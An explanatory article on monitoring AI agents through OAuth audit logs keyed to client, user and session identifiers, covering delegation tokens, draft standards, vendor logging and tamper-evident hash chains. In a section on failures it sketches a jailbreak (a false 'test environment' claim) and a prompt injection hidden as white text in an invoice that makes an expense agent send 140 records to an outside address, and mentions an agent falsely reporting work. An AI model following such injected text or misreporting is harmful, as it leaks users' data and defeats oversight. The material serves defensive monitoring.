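# Monitoring AI agents through audit logs keyed to client identifiers

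## Client identifiers, delegated access and the ways an agent goes wrong

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out by calling other software, for example to query a database, file a form or send a message. The services that receive these calls can log them. If the agent has its own registration, each log entry can include a client identifier, the name the agent is registered under. An operator can collect every entry with that identifier to see what the agent did for all of its users, and can search them for signs that the agent is malfunctioning or that somebody is manipulating it. This is access-level monitoring, which uses only records of the agent's requests and not its prompts or reasoning.

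### An agent as a software client

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the body that standardizes internet protocols, describes an agent as a loop. A user or another system gives the agent a task. The agent sends the task to the language model with its context, such as standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text that selects a tool, and the agent calls that tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. The loop ends when the model or the agent's program logic determines that the task is finished. Only the program around the model therefore contacts outside services. Anything that enters the context, including a document written by a stranger, can influence the next call.

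None of this is visible to the service at the other end, which receives a request from a piece of software. For that reason South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent as a client application to which the established rules for client applications apply. South also points out that in a conventional application the user clicks a button or submits a form, which is a clear, auditable expression of what she wants, whereas an agent has to work out what she wants from free text, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. The log entry for an agent's call therefore records the agent's interpretation of the user's choice rather than the choice itself.

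### One delegated request, step by step

Software usually obtains permission to act for a person through OAuth 2.0, defined in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data typically asked for her password. This gave it far more access than it needed, and she could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application using it. OAuth gives the application its own credentials and distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is the person who can grant access, and the client is the application that requests it. The authorization server checks who is making the request and issues access tokens, and the resource server holds the data or function being accessed.

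The client must first register with the authorization server, which issues it a client identifier (client_id), a string that is unique only within that server. The identifier is not a secret, so a client that needs to prove its identity uses a separate credential, such as a private key.

An invented example shows the mechanism at work. A company has 400 employees who use an expense assistant, an agent that reads receipts and files expenses. The company registered the assistant once, so all 400 employees share the client identifier "expense-assistant". The assistant makes about 50 calls per employee per day (looking up travel policy, checking earlier expenses, uploading receipts, filing), or 20,000 calls in all. For one employee, number 217, the first request runs as follows:

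1. She asks the assistant to file a hotel receipt. The assistant sends her browser to the company's authorization server with its client identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, here to read and to write expenses.
2. She signs in to the authorization server and approves. The assistant never handles her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, which represents her approval.
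4. The assistant contacts the authorization server directly, authenticates itself with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The assistant calls the expense system, which is the resource server, and presents the token.
6. The expense system checks the token, files the expense and writes a log entry.

She does not repeat steps 1 to 4 for each transaction, because one access token usually covers many. As Kasselman and colleagues note, the token therefore tends to allow more than any one transaction needs. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so an approval she gave in March may still be in use in September.

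The mandatory checks in step 6 all concern the token, so they do not establish whether the hotel bill was really €184. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires a resource server that receives a token in the common JWT format to verify that the token is an access token and not some other kind, that the expected authorization server issued it, that it is meant for this resource server, that its signature is valid and that it has not expired. The resource server should then use the scopes, together with any other information it has, to allow or refuse the call.

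The token in this example identifies the assistant in its client_id field and the employee in its subject field (sub). This is delegation, in which the agent acts for a user but remains identifiable as a separate party. The alternative is impersonation, in which the agent uses the user's own credentials and the log shows only the user. South wrote in October 2025 that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. Such logs have no client identifier to group by, so the monitoring described here isn't possible.

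OAuth is old but still used in this field. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools, requires OAuth 2.1. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that delegation and scopes mean the same thing in this later version as they did before.

### The access record and the agent trace

An access record is a log entry stating who requested which action on which resource, when, and whether the server allowed it. The expense system might write this one for the hotel receipt:

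| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 | when the request arrived |
| client_id | expense-assistant | the software that made the request |
| sub | employee-217 | the person whose authority it used |
| server | expenses.example.com | the resource server that received the call |
| action | create | the operation requested |
| resource | expense 88213 | the object of the operation |
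| scope | expenses.write | the permission that covered it |
| decision | allowed | the outcome of the server's check |
| request_id | r-5f02 | a label for finding the same request in other logs |

An agent trace is a fuller record of a run, with prompts, tool calls, results and any reasoning text. For the same step it would contain:

1. the assistant's standing instructions, including a limit of €200 a night for hotels;
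2. the employee's request to file the attached receipt for her trip to Lyon;
3. the text that the assistant extracted from the receipt: one night, €184;
4. the model's reasoning text, which notes that the price is under the limit and takes cost center 4410 from the travel booking;
5. the call to the expense system, complete with amount, date, category and cost center;
6. the expense system's reply, with the new expense number and the status "submitted";
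7. the running time and the cost of the model calls.

If the assistant had misread the receipt and filed €1,840, every field of the access record would have been the same, unless the expense system also logs request contents. The error would be obvious in the trace, where the receipt text and the filed amount appear a few lines apart.

A trace can lack the permissions under which an agent acted, which an access record contains. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer keep permissions or the agent's reasoning. The reasoning is even patchier as evidence, because a tool can log only what the agent puts into words. Some software reconstructs likely reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues caution that the result is an inference,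 not something the agent produced.

The two kinds of record also originate in different places. Most of the tools in the review run inside the agent's own software, where they have rich context but depend on that software to expose it. A smaller group captures calls at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. This also covers activity that nobody instrumented from the inside, but somebody then has to work out which agent activity each call belonged to. A resource server's access log has the same strength and weakness. The expense system writes its entry whether or not the assistant's developer set up any logging, but the entry doesn't show why the call was made.

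### Four failures with valid credentials

*Hallucination* is output that states or relies on something false or non-existent. Suppose a receipt comes with no travel booking, so the assistant's context contains no cost center, but the assistant supplies 4471 anyway. The expense system will probably reject the filing if no such cost center exists, but if 4471 belongs to the legal department, the filing goes through and the expense is charged to that department.

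*Faulty reasoning* is a wrong inference or plan drawn from inputs that may themselves be correct. For example, the expense system is slow, and the assistant receives an accurate timeout message after filing a train ticket. The assistant wrongly concludes that the filing failed and files the ticket again, so the employee now has two expenses for one journey.

In a *jailbreak*, a user's input gets the model to ignore its rules. The company has instructed the assistant never to file an expense without a receipt, but the expense system does not enforce that rule. An employee who has no receipt for a €90 taxi ride writes that this is a test environment where the rule is suspended, and the assistant files the expense.

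*Prompt injection* also works through text, but the agent follows instructions in material it reads rather than instructions the user wrote. A hotel's PDF invoice might contain white text on a white background telling any assistant that processes the file to gather the guest's expenses from the past year and post them to a web address. The employee sees a normal invoice, but the assistant reads 140 old expenses, all within the scope she approved, and sends them to that address. The expense system's log shows only the reading, because the posting goes to someone else's server.

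Each of these requests carries a genuine token, issued to the registered assistant with the employee's approval, and the expense system has good reason to allow nearly all of them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that authentication establishes who is making a request but not what that party will do next, and that even a perfectly authenticated agent can leave its mandate a moment later because of an injected instruction or a hallucinated tool call. They add that OAuth does not prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker's input induces a properly authorized program to use its privileges against the wrong target.

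Stronger credentials don't close this gap. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying an agent's keys to hardware, lists among its attackers a "content injector", who can steer the agent's tool calls by controlling text it reads. This attacker doesn't need to steal a key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text cannot cause the model to disclose them. This rule is sensible and protects the credentials, but it doesn't stop the agent from using them for the wrong call. An operator looking for these four failures therefore can't rely on failed logins or forged tokens, and has to examine which permitted actions the agent takes, how often, and in what order.

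### Grouping records by client

Sorting those records by client identifier first, and by user second, helps reveal faults in the agent itself, because all 400 employees share one set of instructions and one underlying model. A single identifier still covers many separate sessions. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* points out that a client_id names the type of agent, not the particular session. Suppose an update to the instructions leads the assistant to file a duplicate in one call out of every 500. An employee who makes 50 calls a day will meet a duplicate about once in ten working days, and may well think it was her own mistake. Across the whole client there are 40 a day, all of the same kind and all beginning on the day of the update. That pattern isn't visible in a single entry, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent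 Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing audit mechanisms often capture only isolated events. Sorting by client helps less with jailbreaks, which usually start with one person. That person's 50 calls are a quarter of one percent of the day's total, so the operator will have to break the client's records down by user to find them.

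## How a log entry is tied to an agent, its session and its user

An operator can sort records by client and then by user only if each record names both. Many records name only the user, because the agent signed in as the user. Several specifications and proposals describe credentials that would identify the client and the user separately. They range from published standards to one person's draft, so they are better evidence of what logs could contain than of what most contain today.

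### When the log shows only the user

The quickest way to give an agent access is to share a credential with it. An employee hands over her password, an API key (a fixed secret that a program sends with every request) or the cookie that keeps her browser signed in. Every service then records the agent's calls under her name, as South described in 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), which one of the foundation's community groups wrote for the US standards agency, ranks this practice as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the group reported private equity firms whose assistants use a partner's credentials to open email and document stores when examining acquisition targets, and insurance companies whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These accounts show that the practice has reached regulated businesses,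 but the response gives no counts to show how common it is there.

If a claim decision is disputed, an investigator can't tell from such a log whether the adjuster or the agent made it. Monitoring people also becomes harder. The OpenID Foundation group points out that rate limits and anomaly detectors rely on each credential belonging to one actor with consistent habits. Suppose employee 217 normally opens the expense system four times a month, then gives her password to an agent that makes 50 calls a day. A detector will probably raise an alert about her, but if the security team dismisses it, the detector may come to treat 50 calls a day as normal for her account. A thief who later steals the password can then make 50 calls a day without standing out.

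### Three names in one token

Delegation avoids this by identifying the user and the agent separately in the token. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends delegation over impersonation for anything beyond simple tool-like operations. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its document is guidance, not a protocol standard. Kasselman and colleagues, whose draft is also informational, want every audit log to record the agent and any user it acts for.

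Here is a decoded access token for employee 217's hotel receipt, without the fields for expiry and cryptographic keys:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-217",
  "client_id": "expense-assistant",
  "scope": "expenses.read expenses.write",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://attester.example.com",
    "sub": "https://attester.example.com/instances/sess-58c1",
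    "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the authorization server that issued the token and the resource server that should accept it. If the expense system logged only the subject field (`sub`), the entry would look the same as one for an expense the employee entered herself.

Adding client_id lets the operator separate what the user did on the expense system's own web page from what the assistant did for her. The actor claim, act, identifies the party acting for her, which in this token is a single session, sess-58c1. If she has two conversations open with the assistant, only this field distinguishes them.

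Published standards define all three fields. The client_id and sub fields come from the JWT profile that lists the expense system's mandatory checks, and act comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). Recent proposals differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in client_id. The Coalition for Secure AI puts an agent identifier in the sub field inside act, usually written act.sub. South allows either act or azp, an older field for the "authorized party". The example token has the platform in client_id and the session in act.sub. An operator who counts distinct act.sub values in two services' logs might therefore find one agent in the first and 900 sessions in the second for the same day's work. Before merging the logs, the operator needs to know which convention each authorization server follows.

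Agents also work without a user. The expense assistant might run every night to delete abandoned drafts, with permission the company gave the assistant itself. In the example token's format, the session's identifier then moves up into the main sub field, because the agent is using its own authority. A report that lists "users" by sub will include these sessions among the employees unless someone filters them out.

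### One identifier for many sessions

The session entry in the example follows a proposal, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026). This individual draft was first published in July 2026, is due to expire on 5 January 2027, and builds on another draft by the same author. It shows how per-session attribution could work with existing OAuth mechanisms, but it is not evidence that products offer this.

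McGuinness wants services to be able to tell apart the many agent instances that share a client identifier, one for each user session, task or delegated workflow. If 60 employees have sessions open at once, employee 217's session may get stuck in a loop and keep filing the same train ticket. If client_id is the agent's only identifier, the expense system can block "expense-assistant", but this also stops the other 59 sessions. Blocking the combination of client and user leaves other employees' sessions running, but it also stops any second session that employee 217 has open, such as one preparing a trip report. The records of her two sessions are also interleaved, so two readings of the travel policy a minute apart could mean that one session lost what it had read and read it again, or that each session read it once.

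The Model Context Protocol used to provide a partial substitute. Under its November 2025 version, a server could issue a session identifier at the start of a connection, and the client had to send it with every later request. The next version removes this identifier so that any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms that this version went live on 28 July with the "stateless core". Operators who grouped a server's log by session identifier now need another key.

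Each request now carries the client's name and version. This could help an operator tell whether a fault began with an update, but the client fills in the field itself, and all sessions of one version have the same value. A server can also create its own identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, and have the model pass it back as an argument in later calls. A log that includes arguments would link those calls, but only if the model copies the number correctly, so the link is least reliable for an agent that invents identifiers.

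### How a session identifier reaches the log

McGuinness proposes a field called agent_instance_id. An "attester", the service that vouches for agent sessions, creates the value. It must be unique among all the sessions that the attester vouches for, and must stay the same for as long as the session exists. For the hotel receipt, the identifier would travel as follows:

1. The platform starts session sess-58c1 and gives it a cryptographic key of its own.
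2. The attester signs a short statement with the agent_instance_id, the client identifier and a fingerprint of the session's key. The statement may also name the platform and the model. In McGuinness's worked example it expires after five minutes.
3. The session sends the statement to the authorization server, together with the authorization code from the employee's approval, and proves that it holds the key.
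4. The authorization server checks the attester's signature, confirms that the client has listed this attester as one it trusts, and compares the keys. It then issues an access token with the session's identifier in act.sub.
5. The expense system checks the token and a new proof of the key, and writes act.sub into its log entry.

Once a client has registered for this scheme, the authorization server must refuse any token request from it that lacks a statement. The only exceptions are token refreshes and kinds of request that agent sessions never make. Without this rule, a session could omit the statement, obtain an ordinary token and drop out of the per-session log unnoticed.

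McGuinness forbids using a session's existing key as its name because platforms routinely replace keys. If the platform moved sess-58c1 to another machine at noon and gave it a new key, a log that used keys as names would show one agent stopping at noon and another starting. With a separate identifier, the morning's and afternoon's calls remain one sequence.

The optional model field can help the operator investigate the duplicate filings that began on the day of an update. If the token includes the model's name and version, the operator can compare the calls made under each version. Some calls made soon after an update may still be logged under the old version. A token in McGuinness's worked example lasts 30 minutes, so one issued at 13:55 would still contain the old model's name at 14:20, after an upgrade at 14:00. Refreshing the token without a new statement keeps the old name in place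 for longer. The field also describes only the main model, and a platform may send some steps of a task to other models.

### Chains of agents

An agent can start another agent to do part of its work. Suppose session sess-58c1 wants to know whether the employee has already claimed the hotel bill, and starts a sub-agent on a smaller model to go through her earlier expenses. Under McGuinness's proposal the sub-agent has its own identifier and its own signed statement. It presents these to the authorization server with the first session's access token and receives a new token, limited here to reading expenses. The new token's act entry contains the old one:

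```json
"sub": "employee-217",
"client_id": "expense-assistant",
"scope": "expenses.read",
"act": {
  "sub": "https://attester.example.com/instances/sess-7d20",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://attester.example.com/instances/sess-58c1"
  }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the sub-agent that makes the call, and the inner entry identifies the session that started it. If sess-7d20 reads 140 expenses, the operator can trace those calls to sess-58c1 and to employee 217. The operator can also trace sub-agents' calls to a session that an attacker has manipulated, because that session's identifier stays in every token the sub-agents obtain this way.

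The chain is complete only if every agent in it goes back to an authorization server that follows these rules. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to her personal agent, then to a specialized agent, and then to an outside company's agent. The last service may be able to identify only the final agent, not the person or the agents in between. McGuinness leaves chains that cross platforms or companies to be governed by whatever agreements those parties have.

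Some token designs leave a gap elsewhere in the record. South describes formats called Biscuits and Macaroons, which let an agent make a more restricted copy of its own token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This is faster and suits loosely connected agents, but the authorization server receives no request to log, so the resource server's log is the first place the handover can appear.

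Tools create a similar gap, because an agent often calls a tool server that then calls the service holding the data. South noted in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol had not fully standardized how the tool server proves its identity for this second call, so developers often built their own solutions. If the tool server uses its own account, the data service logs the tool server instead of the agent. If it forwards the agent's token, the data service logs the agent as the caller, although the tool server made the request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding because it makes tokens easier to steal, and recommend that the tool server exchange the agent's token for a new one.

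### Who vouches for the session

A session identifier is only as good as the attester that issues it. McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance.

In *platform self-attestation*, the attester is the agent platform's management software. The identifier comes from the platform's internal records, so its reliability depends on how well the platform separates that software from the agents it runs. This may be enough for the expense assistant if the company trusts the platform and mainly wants to find faults.

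*Hardware-rooted attestation* adds evidence from a protected area of the processor, which can prove what software is running there, so the evidence does not rest on the platform's word alone. It covers the environment the agent runs in but does not show whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

*Independent attestation* comes from a party other than the platform's operator. For example, a company could vouch for its own agent sessions on a vendor's platform. If the two later disagree about which session deleted a file, the company does not have to rely on the vendor's session numbering.

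McGuinness does not define a token field for the level of assurance, on the grounds that the level is the authorization server's judgment rather than an attested fact. An operator who wants the level in the log has to add a local field or keep a list of attesters and their levels.

At every level, the authorization server can check the attester's signature but not whether the attester gives each session a unique identifier. If an attester gives one identifier to a pool of 20 sessions, the log again mixes their calls. If it reuses yesterday's identifier for a different session today, the operator may blame the wrong session. When an agent runs on a user's own computer, the platform can confirm only that it opened the session for a signed-in account. Someone who has stolen an employee's platform login can therefore start sessions that the log will attribute to that employee.

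Session identifiers also reduce privacy, because they link every request in a session across all the services the agent contacts. McGuinness therefore recommends that a session last no longer than its task, and that its identifier not become a permanent pseudonym for the user. Short sessions also limit what an operator can learn from a session identifier, since the operator must group log entries by client identifier to see a fault that recurs across many sessions.

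### Who vouches for the client

The company registered the expense assistant by hand, so it knows whose software the client identifier refers to. But many agents connect to services that have no prior record of them, and the operators of those services may not know whose software an identifier refers to. The Model Context Protocol project describes this as a basic difficulty, since nobody can know in advance which clients will connect to which servers.

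Its earlier solution was *dynamic client registration*, an OAuth standard (RFC 7591). A program sends a description of itself to the authorization server and immediately receives a client identifier, with no person involved. South calls this a critical security flaw when the registration address is open to the public, because it creates many anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. If one of them behaves oddly, the operator has nobody to contact.

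The method can also split one agent's log entries across many identifiers. If the expense assistant were a desktop program that registered separately on each laptop, the 400 employees would have 400 client identifiers. The duplicates from the faulty update would be spread across them, so grouping by client would be no better than grouping by user.

*Client ID Metadata Documents*, a draft of the OAuth working group, replaces the arbitrary string with a web address. The expense assistant's identifier might be `https://assistant.example.com/client.json`, and the file at that address gives the assistant's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send authorization codes. The server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the web address exactly, and can check the domain against its list of trusted domains. All 400 copies of the desktop program can use the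 same address, and so can copies that connect to other companies' services, where a conventional identifier would have no meaning. An operator with access to several services' logs could therefore group entries from all of them by that address.

Control of a web address is still only modest proof of identity. The sample file in the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page specifies no client authentication and has the authorization code sent to the user's own computer. The file's address is public, so another program on that computer could present it as its own identifier. Authenticating with a private key would make this harder, but the specification leaves that optional. South considers metadata documents somewhat more robust than dynamic registration but still insufficient as an identity for an agent.

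The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, recommends metadata documents but does not require them. Clients that support every method should first use an identifier they have already registered with the server, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and should ask the user to enter the details if none of these is available. The November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), already recommended metadata documents and allowed dynamic registration. The new version deprecates dynamic registration but still permits it for older servers. The project promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so operators should expect anonymous client identifiers in their logs until at least the middle of 2027.

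### Shared agents and browser agents

OAuth assumes that a client acts for one person at a time, which doesn't fit agents in group chats. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because she can, and it may reveal a salary to a channel member who has no right to see it. The payroll system's access record would show a permitted request with her name in the subject field, but not who asked the question or who read the answer.

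The company could give the agent its own account, with only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. This would prevent the leak, but the log would then record the agent as the subject and no person. To find out whose question led to which request, the operator would have to match the access records with the chat system's log. South found no widely used protocol that supports such shared agents.

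Agents that operate a web browser present the opposite problem, because they have a user but no client identifier. South cites OpenAI's Operator, which controlled a web page's buttons and forms. If employee 217 lets such an agent file her hotel receipt through the expense system's web page, the agent works inside her signed-in session and never requests its own token. The expense system's server can hardly distinguish the agent's clicks from hers. If an agent controls the browser through a tool server, that server's log may identify the agent, but the expense system's log still shows only the employee.

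Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force when South wrote, would have browser agents sign their web requests cryptographically. A website could then record which agent platform sent each request, even when the network address changes. The signature identifies the platform but not the session or the user's delegation, so it would restore about as much detail as a client identifier provides. The website would have to get the user's name from her login.

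### Which key answers which question

The table lists the four ways to group access records from the example token. The first three need only fields from published standards, while the last depends on a proposal such as McGuinness's.

| Log key | Fields | Question the operator can answer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | sub | What happened under employee 217's authority? | Whether she acted herself or through an agent |
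| Client | client_id | What did the expense assistant do for all 400 employees, and did that change after an update? | Which user or session a pattern comes from |
| Client plus user | client_id and sub | What did the assistant do for employee 217, and does it differ from what it did for her colleagues? | Which of her sessions made each call |
| Instance | act.iss and act.sub | What did one session do, in what order, and which session should the operator stop? | Whether the attester gave each session its own identifier, and whether other sessions have the same fault |

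## What audit records contain, and how they are joined and protected

Grouping log entries by client or session works only if the servers record those identifiers and nobody alters the entries afterwards. Kasselman and colleagues propose a minimum set of fields for an audit entry. The documentation of three current products shows how much of this an operator can get today.

### The minimum fields

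Kasselman and colleagues treat logging as a security control, because agents may take sensitive actions on their own and an investigator has to be able to reconstruct them later. Their July 2026 draft lists seven items that every deployment "must" record, although an informational draft binds nobody who doesn't adopt it. For employee 217's hotel receipt, the items would look like this:

| Item | Hotel receipt | Purpose |
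|---|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | expense-assistant | Separates the agent's calls from the user's own and allows grouping |
| Delegated subject, if there is one | employee-217 | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Resource or tool | expense 88213 | Lets an investigator list everything the agent touched |
| Action requested and decision | create, allowed | Separates what the agent did from what it only attempted |
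| Time and correlation identifier | 10:42:07, r-5f02 | Puts events in order and links entries in different logs |
| Posture or risk state behind the decision | approved software version | Helps explain why the server allowed or refused the call |
| Remediation or revocation, with its cause | none | Shows when the agent lost access, and why |

"Posture" means the condition of the agent's software and surroundings. For example, a server might refuse to issue a token to a copy of the assistant that runs an unapproved version. The last item is needed because if the security team cuts the assistant off at 15:00 and no log records this, an analyst may later assume the assistant was idle.

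None of the seven items records why the agent acted. The draft calls for recording causes only for changes in access. An entry for an expense charged to cost center 4471 would meet the minimum whether the employee supplied that number or the assistant invented it.

Kasselman and colleagues also want resource servers to log an access token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, since a thief who found the token in the logs could use it until it expired. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the token, and the token cannot feasibly be recovered from it. Calls made with the same token produce the same hash, so investigators can use it to link log entries.

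### Three products' logs

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, registers agents at two levels. A "blueprint" is the template for an agent, and each "agent identity" is a copy made from it. An agent identity is a lasting entry in the company's directory, not a single session, although Microsoft describes it as a running instance. The property `agentType` distinguishes blueprints, agent identities and agents' user accounts from ordinary people and programs, and `blueprintId` links each agent identity to its template. If the company created an agent identity of the expense assistant for each of 12 departments, an investigator would group by `blueprintId` to see the whole assistant and by `appId` to see one department's copy.

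Those properties appear in the log of directory changes, such as the creation of a new agent, and the sign-in log has a similar filter. An agent's calls to email, calendars and other Microsoft data go into a separate log, the Graph activity log. According to Microsoft's FAQ on agent identities, this log records an agent identity as an ordinary application and an agent's user account as an ordinary user. To identify the agents, the operator has to match the entries with the sign-in log.

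According to the same list, audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, which conflicts with the documentation of `agentType`. An operator should therefore inspect entries from the company's own directory before relying on that property. A program that fetches the logs must send a special request header to receive two of the values, including the one for agents' user accounts. Operators should also review older alert rules, which don't recognize the new values, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*.

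Auth0, another identity service, separates the agent from its clients. Auth0's *Agents as Principal* describes an agent as an entry with a stable `agent_id` but no credentials, which authenticates through one or more linked clients. The company could register one client for Europe and one for the United States and link both to the same agent. Grouping log entries by `agent_id` would collect the assistant's entries from both regions, while grouping them by `client_id` would separate the regions. The query tool Steampipe lists `client_id` among the fields of an Auth0 log entry.

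According to Auth0's *Agent ID in Tenant Logs*, Auth0 records the `agent_id` when it issues a token. This log therefore doesn't show what the agent does with the token. If tokens last an hour and employee 217 uses the assistant throughout an eight-hour day, Auth0 records about eight events while the expense system records 50 calls. Logging the `agent_id` is still an "Early Access" feature, and customers have to ask for it.

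Linking a client to an agent is also optional and reversible. According to Auth0's *Associate an Agent with a Client*, once an administrator removes the link, the client's new tokens no longer identify the agent, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire. An operator who searched only by `agent_id` would see the assistant's records stop in one region while it continued to work there. Searching by `client_id` as well would find the missing records.

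Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of cooperating agents, logs tool calls. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* lists nine types of event. Five concern security: authentication, three kinds of access decision (for tools, for other agents and for administrative functions), and the outcome of each tool call. The other four record changes in who shares a resource. The entry for a tool call contains the user, agent, tool, session, duration and any error.

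Solace deliberately keeps prompts, model responses and tool arguments out of the audit stream. A call to a customer database is therefore logged with the names of the tool and the user, but none of the customer's data. The documented fields don't include a client identifier, so an investigator has to group records by `agentName`.

Severity levels also need care, because Solace logs a refused tool request as a warning but a granted one at DEBUG, a level that operators often discard to save space. Audit entries have no separate level setting, so discarding DEBUG entries also discards the record of which requests were granted. The entries for completed tool calls would remain, because Solace logs them at a higher level.

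### Joining the records of one request

No single log covers the whole path of a request. Suppose the company has a gateway between the assistant and its tools. Three systems then hold entries relevant to the hotel receipt:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | 10:31:50 | issued token with hash 9c3e to expense-assistant for employee-217 |
| Gateway | 10:42:06 | request r-5f02, token hash 9c3e, tool "file expense", allowed |
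| Expense system | 10:42:07 | request r-5f02, token hash 9c3e, created expense 88213, allowed |

An investigator who starts from expense 88213 finds the correlation identifier, r-5f02, in the expense system's entry and searches the gateway's log for it. The authorization server's entry can't contain this identifier, because the server issued the token more than ten minutes before the request existed and the token covered other requests too. The investigator finds that entry by the token's hash instead.

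The joined entries can also help explain the duplicate train ticket. If both filings have the same request identifier, the assistant's networking code probably resent one request automatically after the timeout. Different identifiers suggest that the model filed the ticket again. This evidence is reliable only if the identifiers are assigned correctly, so the gateway should create them itself. The agent's own software might omit an identifier or use it twice.

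Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by user and time. This becomes unreliable when an agent makes several calls within a second and the servers' clocks differ by two seconds.

Each product's correlation identifier covers a different part of a request's path. Microsoft suggests using the correlation ID in Entra's sign-in log to identify who was behind an event. Solace's platform includes a trace identifier for each request in its operational logs but not in its audit entries, so the two have to be joined through a task identifier. Auth0 documents a correlation value that links administrative changes to the requests that caused them, but it doesn't help with an agent's calls to other services.

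### Four types of record in the auditing draft

Joining logs in this way takes an investigator back to the token but not to what the user asked for. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the trail to start with the user's instruction. Their draft of May 2026 proposes four types of record:

- An *interaction record* captures what passes between user and agent, including prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. Here it would contain the employee's request to file the attached receipt.
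- An *action record* captures a call at the point where it takes effect, such as the creation of expense 88213.
- A *delegation record* captures a transfer of authority, with its scope and limits. The assistant's platform would write one when the session starts a sub-agent to read earlier expenses.
- An *authorization transition record* captures a change in permissions, such as an approval, a revocation or an expiry. In sequence, these records show what the assistant was allowed to do at any moment. If the employee withdrew her approval on 10 September, a call that the expense system allowed on 14 September would stand out as a server error.

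All four types share a trace identifier, and a `parent_id` field points to the earlier event that led to the current one. Here is a shortened version of the draft's example of an action record, adapted to the hotel receipt:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "expense-assistant" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-217" },
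  "action": {
    "target": "expenses.example.com",
    "operation": "create_expense"
  }
}
```

The value int-001 identifies the interaction record with her request. This comes closer than the seven minimum fields to recording why the agent made the call, but it identifies the instruction the agent was working on, which may not be what caused the call. In the attack with white text in the invoice, the assistant reads 140 old expenses because it follows instructions in that text. The `parent_id` of those calls would probably still point to the employee's harmless request.

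The trace identifier can travel in the access token or in the header of each request. If it is in the token, the authorization server can log it too, and the investigator no longer needs the token's hash to make the link. But the assistant would then need a new token for each task.

The user's software, the agent and the service each write their own records, so an investigator can compare them. If the agent's records show one train ticket and the expense system's show two, the expense system's records are better evidence of what it received. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft requires services to log the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. The draft is a first version with placeholder field names, so for now it is a design that products could adopt.

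### Tamper evidence

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration must be detectable. Numbering the entries offers a little protection. Each process in Solace's platform numbers its audit events from 1, so a missing number in a complete log points to a missing entry. But someone who can edit the log can also renumber it. Solace doesn't hash or seal its records and leaves that protection to the system that stores them, which might allow each entry to be written once and never changed.

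A hash chain makes quiet editing much harder. The logging system computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint together. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

```
1  10:42:05  read travel policy     hash(entry 1)        = a41c
2  10:42:07  create expense 88213   hash(entry 2, a41c)  = 7be0
3  10:42:31  read expense 88100     hash(entry 3, 7be0)  = 19d5
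```

If an intruder changes "create" to "read" in the second entry, anyone who recomputes its fingerprint gets e352 instead of 7be0. If the intruder also replaces 7be0 with e352, the third entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint depends on the old value. The intruder would have to recompute every later fingerprint, which is easy for someone who controls the whole file. The operator therefore sends a copy of the latest fingerprint, 19d5, to a separate system every minute or so. A rewritten chain would end in a value that differs from the copy. Entries made since the last copy can still be changed without detection.

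Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a "transparency log" for this purpose, a register to which records can only be added and which returns a signed receipt for each one. One party can run the log and another the audit store, so nobody has to trust a single operator. The draft combines this with attestation, which gives evidence of what software produced a record. Neither method ensures that an entry is true, so if the assistant reports that it checked a receipt when it didn't, the chain will preserve the false report.

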